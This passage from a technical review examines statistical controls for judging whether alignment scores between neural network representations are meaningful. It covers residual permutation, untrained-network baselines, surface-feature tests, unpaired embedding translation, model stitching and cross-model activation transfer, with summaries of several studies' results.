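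The comparison is strict, because Jia lists nine kinds of control and the best of nine noisy scores will usually beat a single one. If the real features were interchangeable with the controls, they would come first about one time in ten, or in 43 of the 432 configurations. They came first in 67, which is only modest evidence of a real relation, but the negative averages don't show that the features are worse than random ones. Against circular shifts alone, the average difference was +0.0023, although only 27% of the comparisons were positive.

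### Removing nuisance variables first

Researchers often want to exclude known influences, such as a token's position or frequency, from an alignment. They regress every column of X and Y on these nuisance variables and keep the residuals, the parts the regression does not explain. Shuffling the residuals gives the wrong baseline even if the original elements were exchangeable.

For example, suppose there are three elements, at positions 1, 2 and 3. Removing the mean and the linear effect of position from any column of X or Y leaves a multiple of (1, −2, 1), so every column of X has a correlation of 1 or −1 with every column of Y, whatever the networks have learned. If the researcher now shuffles the residuals of Y, four of the six possible orders halve the strength of these correlations. The true pairing looks better than most shuffles because both sets of residuals satisfy the same constraints,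 which most shuffles break.

With n elements and g nuisance variables (counting the mean), both networks' residuals lie in the same space of n − g dimensions. For two unrelated networks with p columns each, the squared canonical correlations average about p/(n − g) before shuffling and p/n afterwards. For example, a researcher might remove the identity of 2,000 distinct words from 10,000 tokens, using one indicator variable per word. With 1,000 columns per network, the squared correlations would average about 0.125 for the true pairing and 0.10 for the shuffled ones, so the unrelated networks would appear related.

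Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis*, measured the false positive rate in simulations with random data. They used 100 observations, with 16 variables on one side, 20 unrelated variables on the other and 15 nuisance variables. Shuffling the residuals produced false positives 84% of the time instead of 5%. In a second set of simulations, with 20 nuisance variables, the rate fell from 97% with 100 observations to 8% with 1,000. The error is therefore small when the observations greatly outnumber the nuisance variables.

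Their remedy, adapted from Huh and Jhun, is to shuffle in the smaller space. Let M be the n × n matrix that turns a column into its residuals. The researcher finds a matrix Q with n rows and n − g columns such that

QᵀQ = I and QQᵀ = M

Then QᵀX and QᵀY each have n − g rows and the same canonical correlations as the residuals, but their rows no longer obey the shared constraints. Shuffling these rows reduced the false-positive rate to 5.1%. In the three-element example, QᵀX has only one row, so shuffling cannot produce a small p-value.

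Each row of QᵀX mixes many elements, so the rows can't be shuffled by document. Winkler and colleagues adapt a method by Theil that drops g elements and constructs residuals that match the remaining elements one to one, so researchers can restrict the shuffle to whole documents or blocks. The adapted method's false-positive rate was 4.9%, though the result depends on which elements the researcher drops. Neither method works well on data with extreme outliers. When the simulated values came from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, the false-positive rates rose to 14.7% for the QᵀX method and 10.7% for the adapted Theil method.

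The same paper identifies another problem with CCA, even without nuisance variables. An ordinary shuffle correctly tests only the largest canonical correlation, but counting the directions two networks share also requires testing the smaller ones. If the first shared direction is real, its variance stays in the shuffled data and distorts the baseline for the remaining correlations.

The solution is to remove the first k − 1 pairs of canonical variables before shuffling to test the kth pair, and to report the largest of the first k p-values. In simulations with unrelated data, testing every correlation from the same shuffle gave at least one false positive 18% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the stepwise procedure. When one network is wider than the other, the procedure must also keep the wider network's directions that have no partner, because leaving them out produced false positives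 91% of the time.

### Coarse structure

Even when the elements are exchangeable, an unrestricted shuffle may test a broader hypothesis than the researcher intended. Suppose the elements are sentences on known topics, and the map reaches a held-out R² of 0.7 with the original pairing and 0 after an unrestricted shuffle. The gap shows that the pairing matters, but not whether the map predicts anything about a sentence beyond its topic.

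The within-topic shuffle described earlier, applied to both the training and the test set, separates the two. If topic explains 0.6 of the target's variance and the source encodes topic linearly, the refitted map will score about 0.6. The individual sentence then accounts for

(0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25

of the variance that topic leaves unexplained. The map fails to predict three quarters of what distinguishes one sentence from another on the same topic, which an R² of 0.7 against a baseline of 0 would not suggest.

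Dividing by 1 − 0.6 has the same form as the correction by Žliobaitė and Tatti, which was misleading for whitened Procrustes. The division works here because, after the shuffle, a well-regularised least-squares map predicts each topic's average, which is the best prediction available from topic alone. A whitened Procrustes map would add variation around those averages and score lower, so the calculation would exaggerate the role of the individual sentence.

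Researchers can check the assumption that the source encodes topic linearly by predicting Y directly from the topic labels. If the labels reach 0.6 and the within-topic shuffle reaches only 0.4, the source does not fully encode topic in a linear form. In that case, 0.4 is still the right baseline for what the map gets from topic, but it understates how much of Y's variance topic explains.

The size of the categories also affects the baseline. Shuffling within broad topics breaks the match between narrower topics as well as between individual sentences, so comparing against the baseline doesn't separate the two. Very small categories leave too little to shuffle. In a category of two, a random shuffle leaves each sentence with its own partner half the time, so the baseline retains part of the sentence-level match it is meant to exclude.

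Position can play the same role as category. In *Two Stages of Folding*, each element is a pair of residues in a protein. Residues close along the chain are also close in space, so two networks could agree on a great deal just by encoding the separation between residues. A free shuffle might destroy this agreement by matching a pair four positions apart with a pair eighty positions apart. To preserve it, a researcher can shuffle only among pairs with equal separation. The pair at positions 10 and 14 could then exchange matches with the pair at 52 and 56, but not with the pair at 10 and 90. The shuffled score measures how well the map does from separation alone.

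That restriction doesn't account for dependence between pairs. A protein with 200 residues has 19,900 pairs, and every residue appears in 199 of them, so the pairs carry far less information than 19,900 independent pairs would. Swapping whole proteins accounts for both separation and dependence. After truncating the proteins to a common length, the researcher matches the pair at positions 10 and 14 in one protein with the pair at the same positions in another. This preserves the separation and the way pairs share residues. It also preserves absolute position in the chain, so the baseline includes anything the map can learn from position. The researcher should shuffle closely related proteins as a group, because their activations will be similar.

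With only one protein, a circular shift is a partial substitute. It adds the same number to both positions, which preserves their separation. For example, a shift of 42 turns positions 10 and 14 into 52 and 56. The control has to leave out pairs that would run past the end of the chain.

### Marginal statistics that the networks share

Gröger and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the networks have no relation beyond their marginal statistics, so the baseline includes anything visible in X alone or Y alone. Those statistics include not only means and variances but the whole arrangement of the points in each network, such as how many clusters there are and how far apart they lie. If two networks arrange their clusters in the same way, no shuffle can remove that similarity.

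In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that a method they call vec2vec can learn to translate between two text-embedding models without paired examples. An embedding model turns a passage of text into one vector. They trained vec2vec on two sets of a million passages each, with no passage in both. They then translated the embedding of a new passage and looked for the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other model's space. The nearest candidate was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the models.

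In six of the 20 directions tested, translation was unnecessary because the untranslated vectors already matched the right partner at least 99% of the time. These six involve three models built on BERT, an older language model, which probably gave them similar axes. In the other 14 directions, untranslated vectors almost never matched their partners, so vec2vec must have recovered the correspondence from the arrangement of the points.

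The translator in vec2vec is a nonlinear network, but Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gets similar results with a linear map that is close to a rotation. The method works as follows:

1. Centre each model's embeddings, scale them to unit length and group them into 20 clusters.
2. Compute the similarities between cluster centres within each model, which gives two 20 × 20 tables.
3. Find the matching of clusters that makes the two tables agree best. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times to reduce the effect of bad matches.
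4. Describe each embedding by its similarity to the matched centres, and pair it with the average of the 50 most similar embeddings from the other model.
5. Fit a Procrustes rotation to these approximate pairs, then improve it by repeatedly translating, finding new neighbours and refitting.

Each model had about 26,000 sentences, none shared with the other model, and the map found the right partner among 8,192 candidates 96% to 100% of the time. One pair of models needed 30 clusters instead of 20. When the method failed on that pair, accuracy was still about 90%.

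Dar's method ignores the order of the rows, so shuffling only the training pairs would leave its map unchanged apart from random variation. The true and shuffled scores would then show no gap, even though a near-rotation relates the two spaces almost perfectly. If the researcher also shuffled the test pairs, accuracy would fall to about 1 in 8,192, because scoring, unlike fitting, depends on the pairing. Shuffling removes the pairing that a regression relies on, but the data still contain the information needed to recover it.

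These results depend on the two sets of texts covering similar subjects in roughly the same proportions, which they did because both studies drew them from a single collection of questions and answers. When Jha and colleagues applied their trained translators to medical records, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 84% to 1%. Some coarse agreement remained, since the correct record still ranked around 1,400th of 8,192 on average, compared with about 4,100th for a random ordering.

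Images and text also agree only coarsely. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) fitted a rotation between vision and language models without using image–text pairs. For 21 combinations of models, they measured the share of candidates that lay closer to the translated vector than the correct match did. This share averaged 0.154, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect match is 0. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs, scores 0.0006. Among 10,000 captions, the correct one would rank behind about 1,540 others with the unpaired rotation and about six with CLIP.

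The rotation was still good enough to classify photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Schnaus and colleagues also found that CKA on true pairs strongly predicted how well the unpaired method worked.

### When a shuffled score stays high

*Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared marginals can affect a shuffled control. The researchers gave four vision-language models a screenshot and asked them to locate an item on it. The accompanying text either named an outdated location or contained an irrelevant remark. For each of 500 examples, the researchers recorded the model's activations in both conditions and took the difference. The study pairs two states of the same model rather than two networks, but the control works in the same way.

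They found the k directions that best summarised these differences in 400 examples, then measured how much of the squared length of new differences lay along them. In the Pairing-Permuted control, they shuffled which outdated-text state went with which irrelevant-text state before finding the directions. They still scored the result on correctly paired examples, so this is a training-only shuffle.

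| Share captured by 32 of 4,096 directions | Correct pairs | Shuffled pairs | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 0.497 | 0.383 | 0.008 |
| MiniCPM | 0.568 | 0.504 | 0.008 |
| Qwen | 0.624 | 0.506 | 0.008 |
| Holo | 0.640 | 0.511 | 0.008 |

Correct pairs scored higher than shuffled pairs in all 20 comparisons, which covered four models at five values of k. Gong and colleagues repeated the shuffle 20 times for three of the models, and every shuffled score was below the corresponding score for correct pairs. But with 32 directions, the shuffled pairs still captured 77% to 89% of what the correct pairs did.

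The algebra explains why so much survives. Let A and H hold the centred states in the two conditions. The directions come from the covariance of the differences, which is proportional to

(A − H)ᵀ(A − H) = AᵀA + HᵀH − AᵀH − HᵀA

Shuffling leaves AᵀA and HᵀH unchanged and makes the last two terms zero on average. The shuffled directions are therefore roughly those along which the model's states vary most within the two conditions. The differences between conditions mostly lie along the same directions.

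The high shuffled score may be an artefact. If a model's activations vary mainly along a few dozen directions whatever it is doing, those directions would capture much of the difference between almost any two states. Random directions are too weak a baseline to rule this out, because they do not reflect how concentrated the activations are. Alternatively, the two conditions may share a geometry relevant to the task, which the researcher can find without knowing which states belong together.

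Gong and colleagues provide some evidence for the second reading. In 66 cases where the outdated text had caused an error, they subtracted a quarter of the difference along the chosen directions. This restored the correct answer in 60 cases with directions from correct pairs and 59 with directions from shuffled pairs, but only 7 with an equally large edit along random directions. The shuffled directions therefore affect the model's behaviour.

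But the experiment doesn't show that the pairing is unnecessary. Each edit still used the correct pairing, because it started from the true difference between that example's two states, and the shuffled directions only selected which part of that difference to subtract. A better test of the artefact reading would take the 32 main directions from the same model's activations on unrelated prompts. If these captured nearly as much as the shuffled directions, the shuffled score would reflect the model's general tendency to vary along few directions and would be weak evidence about outdated text.

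For two separate networks, the equivalent test is unpaired translation, in which the researcher fits a map on disjoint sets of elements and uses true pairs only for scoring. A score above chance is evidence that the networks share geometry. The average shuffled CKA doesn't provide this evidence even when it is high, because it depends only on the number of elements and each network's effective dimension, and two networks can both have many dimensions but arrange the elements differently.

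If the researcher freely shuffles both the training and the test pairs, the expected held-out R² is zero or below, no matter how similar the two clouds of points are. The shuffled score therefore also can't be interpreted as a measure of the geometry they share.

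## What does a large gap between true and shuffled scores leave unproved, and which controls fill it?

If a linear map between two language models scores 0.7 on true pairs and 0 on shuffled pairs, the score depends on the correct pairing. But the map can use anything that both models encode about a sentence, including its words and length. The gap doesn't show whether the models had to learn anything for the map to work, whether their shared structure has to do with meaning, how strong that structure is, or whether one model could compute with the other's activations.

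### Untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still depend on its input, and similar inputs usually produce similar activations. Two untrained networks can therefore align because both preserve the arrangement of the inputs.

In the simplest case the alignment is perfect. Let Z hold the inputs, with one row per element and d columns, and let each network be a single layer of random weights, so that X = ZA and Y = ZB. If the first network is at least as wide as the input, some matrix A⁺ undoes its weights (AA⁺ = I), and

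XA⁺B = ZAA⁺B = ZB = Y

The linear map A⁺B predicts Y exactly on every element, including new ones, so held-out R² is 1. With many elements, the shuffled score is about 0. This is the largest gap least squares can produce, even though neither network has learned anything.

Real networks are nonlinear, but even untrained ones can score high. Suppose each unit outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the inputs are normally distributed and uncorrelated. A linear function of the input then accounts for (1/4) / (1/2 − 1/(2π)), or about 73%, of each unit's variance. If the layers are much wider than the input, a linear map can recover the input from X, so two such untrained layers would reach a held-out R² of at least about 0.73.

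Untrained language models can align through word identity. Suppose two models each assign a random vector of 1,000 numbers to each of the same 2,000 equally common words, and a researcher fits a map between them on 100,000 tokens. The map has only 2,000 distinct vectors to match, so it explains about half the variance, by the in-sample formula p/(n − 1) with n as the number of distinct words. It does equally well on new occurrences of those words, while a free shuffle scores about −0.01. Testing on words absent from training would reveal the problem, because least squares would score about −1 on them.

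For this control, the researcher gives both networks random weights and refits the map using the same elements, split and layers. Untrained activations may have a different effective dimension from trained ones, so the trained and untrained scores each need their own shuffled null. Lan and colleagues used a randomised copy of Pythia-70m as a baseline of this kind for autoencoder features.

In *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026) ran both the untrained and shuffled controls on a related problem, aligning brain scans from eight people who had looked at photographs. They trained a nonlinear encoder for each person to compress a scan into a code of 32 numbers. Most photographs differed from person to person, so the researchers used an image classifier, ResNet-50, as a common reference. A decoder shared across all eight people had to reconstruct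 the classifier's activations for a photograph from the code of the person who had seen it.

They tested the codes on 128 photographs that four of the people had all seen. For each photograph, they took one person's code, found the nearest code in another person's set and checked whether it belonged to the same photograph. They also computed a silhouette score, which is near 0 when photographs of similar things lie no closer together than other photographs.

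| Reference network | Correct photograph found | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 46.2% | 0.34 |
| Untrained | 6.6% | 0.056 |
| Trained, pairing shuffled | 1.0% | 0.018 |
| Chance | 0.8% | about 0 |

With only the shuffled control, we would attribute the whole gain of 45 points over chance to the trained network. The untrained network achieved about 6 of those points, so roughly an eighth of the gain needed no learning in the reference network. The codes also failed in different ways, with shuffled pairs producing a separate cluster for each person and the untrained network producing a single cloud where everyone's codes overlapped, with almost no grouping by content.

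These encoders are nonlinear and they align brains, so we can't use an eighth to predict the untrained baseline for a linear map between language models. Papathanasiou and colleagues also report a single value for each of the two controls, and don't report how much it would vary between random networks.

Trained networks may share something they learned even when untrained networks also score high. In the linear example above, the untrained score is already 1, so training can't raise it, and may lower it if the two networks learn to discard different details of the input. When the untrained score is this close to the maximum, the researcher can predict Y from the inputs alone and then from the inputs and X together. If adding a trained X improves the prediction more than adding an untrained X does, the difference reflects something the networks learned.

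### Surface features

Trained networks may still align on surface features, such as which word is present or which words tend to occur near it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested two such explanations. They gave language models about 300 words, each near the end of a short prompt. Some prompts, for example, asked the model to think of the word's category, and others asked it to think about how the thing looks or feels. They recorded the activation at the word and compared models using debiased CKA, calibrated with 200 shuffles. At matching relative depths, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models over most of the network.

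Their scrambled-context baseline pools the words of the prompt templates and randomly reassigns them to positions in the prompt. This preserves the vocabulary but destroys the syntax and meaning of the context. As another baseline, they compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it.

Alignment between language models was higher in real contexts than under any baseline, and the gap between real and scrambled contexts grew in deeper layers. The rank-biserial correlation, which measures how completely two sets of scores separate, was above 0.82, so a randomly chosen real-context score would exceed a randomly chosen baseline score at least 91% of the time. The p-values were below 0.0001, but they are less informative than the effect size because the same models recur in many of the pairs, which means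 the scores are not independent.

The results from scrambled contexts are good evidence that the models share more than the identity of each word, but weaker evidence that the lower alignment is due to lost meaning. Scrambled prompts are unlike anything in the training data, and each model may react differently to unfamiliar text, which would also lower the alignment. A grammatical prompt on an irrelevant subject would help separate the two explanations.

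The comparison with Word2Vec and GloVe also does not fully rule out surface features as an explanation. Two language models have more in common with each other than either has with a table of fixed vectors, including similar training text and the splitting of rare words into pieces. A stricter test would regress the fixed vectors out of both models and measure the alignment that remains. It would need far more than 300 words, because the usual Google News version of Word2Vec has 300 columns, and a regression on 300 columns can fit 300 words exactly, leaving no residual. It would also need the special shuffle for residuals described earlier.

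Hu and colleagues also studied how context shifts each word's activation from its value in a neutral prompt. To predict a new word's shift in one model, they took a weighted average of the shifts of about 800 other words in that model. Each word's weight depended on how similar its shift and the new word's shift were in a second model. The predictions correlated with the true shifts, and randomly permuting the weights reduced the correlation to about zero.

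That permutation serves as a shuffled control, and the shifts pass it. But Hu and colleagues report the scrambled-context and fixed-vector baselines only for the arrangement of the words, so surface properties of the words could still explain the shifts. Words that are equally common, or that split into the same number of tokens, might shift in similar ways in every model. If researchers can label such a property, they can test it with the within-category shuffle.

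### Significant but weak alignment

With enough elements, even a trivial alignment can be highly statistically significant. With 10,000 elements, the formula from Shi and colleagues gives debiased CKA a standard deviation of 0.00014 over re-pairings. A CKA of 0.001 would be about seven standard deviations above zero, but useless for almost any purpose.

A small 2026 experiment by an independent researcher illustrates the problem. It compared pairs of six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 texts. For pairs from different families, the highest debiased CKA across all pairs of layers was 0.18 to 0.22, and none of 500 shuffles reached the true value (p just under 0.002). For two Llama models of different sizes, the highest CKA was 0.91.

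The researcher then tested whether ridge maps preserved enough detail to predict the next token. The test applied a linear probe, trained on the target model's own activations, to the mapped activations.

| Map | Accuracy on mapped activations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to Llama 3B | 58.9% | 63.4% on the target's own activations |
| Gemma 2B to Qwen 1.5B | 4.9% | 10.3% estimated ceiling |

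The map between the Llama models preserved 93% of the target's accuracy. This is a useful positive control because it shows that the pipeline can produce a high score when the alignment is strong, which makes a simple bug a less likely cause of the low score between families. However, the Llama models share a tokenizer, which makes them easier to align.

The researcher describes the 10.3% ceiling as how well the two models' predictions agree in the same context, but that is hard to reconcile with the probes' accuracy on their own models' activations, which was 66.8% for Gemma and 75.3% for Qwen. With the same labels, two probes that accurate would both be right, and so agree, at least 42% of the time. The labels must therefore have differed in some places, probably because the models' tokenizers divide the text differently. Some of the poor transfer may come from these mismatched labels rather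 than from weak alignment.

The 4.9% score may also be no better than chance. The test used the 500 most frequent tokens shared by the two vocabularies, and always guessing the most common one could score several percent. A ridge map fitted to shuffled pairs would give the right baseline, because its predictions would be nearly constant and the probe would therefore give nearly the same answer each time.

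Easier tasks showed some transfer between families. A mapped probe told sports news from other news with 71% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but it was near chance on sentiment. The researcher said they were working alone and had been in the field for about four weeks. The transfer tests cover two pairs of small models, one within a family and one across families. Sadeghi and Becker's mapped probes also crossed families and worked well, so transfer between families is not always weak.

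The strength of an alignment is best judged against the score that the same measure gives for two networks known to be similar, such as two training runs of one model from different random weights. A probe mapped from one network to another should be compared with the target network's own probe on the same elements and labels, with a shuffled map as the lower reference point.

### Using the mapped activations

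A probe reads one property from an activation, whereas the rest of a network needs many at once. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* tested whether a receiving network can continue computing from mapped activations. The sender, Pythia-160M, and the receiver, Pythia-410M, share a design and a tokenizer. After each activation was scaled to unit length, a linear map predicted the receiver's activations at two thirds of its depth with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and an R² of 0.88.

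The cosine overstates how well the map works, because the activations share a large offset. If the R² measures variation from the mean in the usual way, the two scores together imply that always predicting the mean would give a cosine of about 0.7. But an R² of 0.88 is still high for this field.

The receiver then answered 396 questions that each required combining several facts, and the researchers counted how often its output contained the right answer.

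| What the receiver worked with at that layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own activations, untouched | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, taken out and put back | 8.8% |
| Its own activations plus a small mapped vector | 9.3% |
| A blend with 30% mapped activations | 4.9% |
| Mapped activations | 0.3% |
| Mapped activations, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from other questions | 0.6% |
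| Zeros | 0.3% |

Putting the receiver's own activations back changed nothing, so the damage came from the mapped activations and not from the method of insertion. The mapped activations were about 80 times too short, with an average length of 0.85 against 68.7 for the receiver's own, but correcting their length recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

In the shuffled row, activations mapped from other questions did about as badly (0.6%) as activations mapped from the right one (0.3% and 0.8%), and each of these percentages represents only one to three questions. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the identity of the question carries the remaining signal. The receiver gained almost nothing from having the right question's activations, even though the map predicted them well.

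A map can explain 88% of the variance and still be useless, because later layers may depend on directions with little variance. The map can get these directions badly wrong while barely lowering R². The receiver was also trained without such errors, so its training gave it no pressure to tolerate them.

The experiment is a weaker test of whether the sender could have helped. Both models read the same prompt, and the sender is the smaller of the two, so it may have had nothing to add. When the sender sent a written summary instead, the receiver scored 8.3%, no better than working alone. With the mapped vector added, the receiver scored 9.3%, but the confidence interval for this small improvement includes zero. The researchers added the vector at a hundredth of its strength, so the edit may have been too weak to matter. Replacement is a clearer test because the receiver only has to do as well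 as before.

Baseline accuracy was also under 10%, and the study covers one pair of models and one layer. Gorbett and Jana had more success when they passed Qwen's activations through Llama's output head, although only from the last one or two layers, where little computation remains.

### The same answers from different information

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that a receiving network can work well with mapped activations even when the two networks don't contain the same information. The paper studies model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small layer called the stitch. Only the stitch is trained. By the usual standard, the networks are compatible if the combination is at least as accurate as the receiver was on its own.

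The stitch is trained on the correct answers, whereas the other maps discussed here are trained on the receiver's activations. Smith and colleagues trained one network to recognise handwritten digits by shape and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the stitch to assign each colour to a digit. The combined network was 100% accurate on the colours, even though the images contained no digits, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

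Another control replaced the sender with random noise, made up of 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class. The digit network classified these copies well through a stitch. A larger network trained on ImageNet photographs also classified its own set of noise clusters well, but only when the noise entered at the third block of layers or later. It scored under 5% when the noise entered before the first or second block, 97% before the third, and 100% from the fourth onwards.

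These successes have a geometric explanation. A linear map can send ten tight clusters to any ten points in the receiver's space if the clusters' centres are linearly independent. Smith and colleagues found that stitching accuracy fell as they increased the noise around each cluster, which fits this account. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label moved up by one, so that the stitched network should classify a seven as an eight. This worked, especially in the later layers, so the stitch can relabel clusters as well as align them.

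Shuffling would not have exposed any of this. If the researcher assigned labels to the noise vectors at random, the stitch could learn nothing and accuracy would fall to chance. The gap between true and shuffled scores would then be close to its maximum, even though the sender contains no information about the world.

The same problem can affect a map fitted between activations. Suppose two networks classify digits on coloured backgrounds, and each digit always appears on its own colour. One network uses shape and the other uses colour. Both sets of activations cluster by class, so a least-squares map between them has a high held-out R² that disappears after shuffling. A researcher can tell the networks apart by testing the map on digits with the wrong background. Given a seven on the background previously used for threes, a map from the colour network would predict the shape network's activations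 for a three.

Conflicting images require the researcher to know which cues the networks might use. Leaving some classes out of the fitting is a more general control. A map based on shared structure should place a new class reasonably close to its correct position, but there is no reason to expect this of a map that only links arbitrary clusters.

An unsuccessful stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have failed to find a good stitch or none may exist. Least squares avoids part of this problem because its formula gives the linear map with the smallest activation error on the training pairs. But as the Pythia result shows, a small error in the activations can still ruin the receiver's answers.

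### A battery of controls

*Fair Fact-Checking* runs eleven controls on its shift and rotation, which map a model's activations for claims in other languages onto those for English claims. For each language, the researchers fitted the shift and rotation on 750 translated claims and applied them at up to three layers. They then measured the AUC of the model's true-or-false judgements on 750 other claims. The table shows averages over eight models and seven languages.

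| Change to the activations | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Fitted shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Fitted shift only | 0.834 |
| Fitted rotation only | 0.844 |
| Ridge map instead of a rotation | 0.786 |
| Fitted rotation at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted to scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

The gap between true and scrambled pairs is 0.232, but the method improves the model by only 0.033. Most of the gap measures the damage done by a wrong rotation. The English-to-English arm confirms this, since fitting a rotation with scrambled pairs lowered AUC from 0.870 to 0.660 even though there was no difference between languages to correct. A rotation that sends activations to the wrong place disrupts the later layers, whatever caused the error.

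The scrambled control therefore shows that matching the two clouds of activations is not enough, but it can't show how much the correct pairing contributes. A better baseline for that is the shift alone, which scrambling doesn't change. It scores 0.834, leaving 0.019 of the 0.033 gain for the correctly paired rotation. The scrambled map also included the correct shift, but its wrong rotation lowered the score far more than the shift raised it.

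Random rotation and random shift test whether any disturbance of the activations would help, and neither improves on the unmodified model. The random shift is the fairer test because it does almost no damage. It has the same length as the fitted shift but a random direction, so its failure to help shows that the direction of the fitted shift matters.

The wrong-layer arm takes a rotation fitted correctly at one layer and applies it at another. Its low score shows that the rotation is specific to its layer, so the gain doesn't come from some general property of the matrix. The low score doesn't show that the chosen layers were the right ones, because each layer needs its own rotation. Testing that choice would require refitting the rotation at the other layers.

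Two controls on English activations check the procedure itself. A map fitted from English to English with correct pairs left the score at 0.870, as expected. Applying the inverse rotation lowered it to 0.842, which suggests that the map's effect depends on its direction and that it doesn't just make activations easier to read in general.

The ridge arm is the least convincing. *Fair Fact-Checking* takes its low score as evidence that the gain comes from restricting the map to rotations. But the researchers fixed the ridge penalty at 1% of the average variance term in XᵀX, with 750 claims and at least 3,072 columns, and a penalty chosen by cross-validation might have done better. The result shows only that this particular ridge map is harmful.

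Each model had only three scrambles, so no single model can have a p-value below 1/4. But the correct map beat all three scrambles in all eight models. If the models were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 4⁸, or 1 in 65,536. The true probability is higher because they were all given the same claims, but the evidence is still strong. The researchers also report z-scores between 1.83 and 8.13, but these deserve little weight because each uses a standard deviation estimated from three numbers.

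The researchers also ran the scrambled and random controls at the layers they had selected for the correct map. A separate search for the scrambled map might have found layers where it did less damage. The damage was much smaller on a second benchmark, where, for one model, the correct map raised agreement with English by 1.4 points and the scrambled map lowered it by 1.6.

### Matching controls to explanations

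The last column of this table gives the result to expect if the alternative explanation is correct.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks preserve the arrangement of their inputs without learning | Refit the map between networks with random weights | The untrained pair scores about as high as the trained pair |
| The map has memorised a vector for each word | Test on words that never occurred in training | The score falls to zero or below |
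| The networks share word identity but not the effect of context | Scramble the context around each word | The alignment hardly changes |
| The networks share only simple co-occurrence patterns | Regress fixed word vectors out of both networks | Little alignment remains |
| The relation is real but weak | Compare with a closely related pair and with the target's own probe | The mapped probe scores far below both |
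| The receiving network can't use the mapped activations | Replace its activations, and separately put its own back | Replacement ruins performance, and putting its own back does not |
| The map joins clusters that reflect different information | Test on elements with conflicting cues, or on classes left out of the fitting | The map predicts the wrong class |
| Any change to the activations would help | Apply a random rotation, and a random shift of the same length | A random change gives a similar gain |
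| Only the means matter | Apply the shift without the rotation | The shift gives the whole gain |
| The map is not specific to its layer | Apply the same map at another layer | The gain is about the same there |
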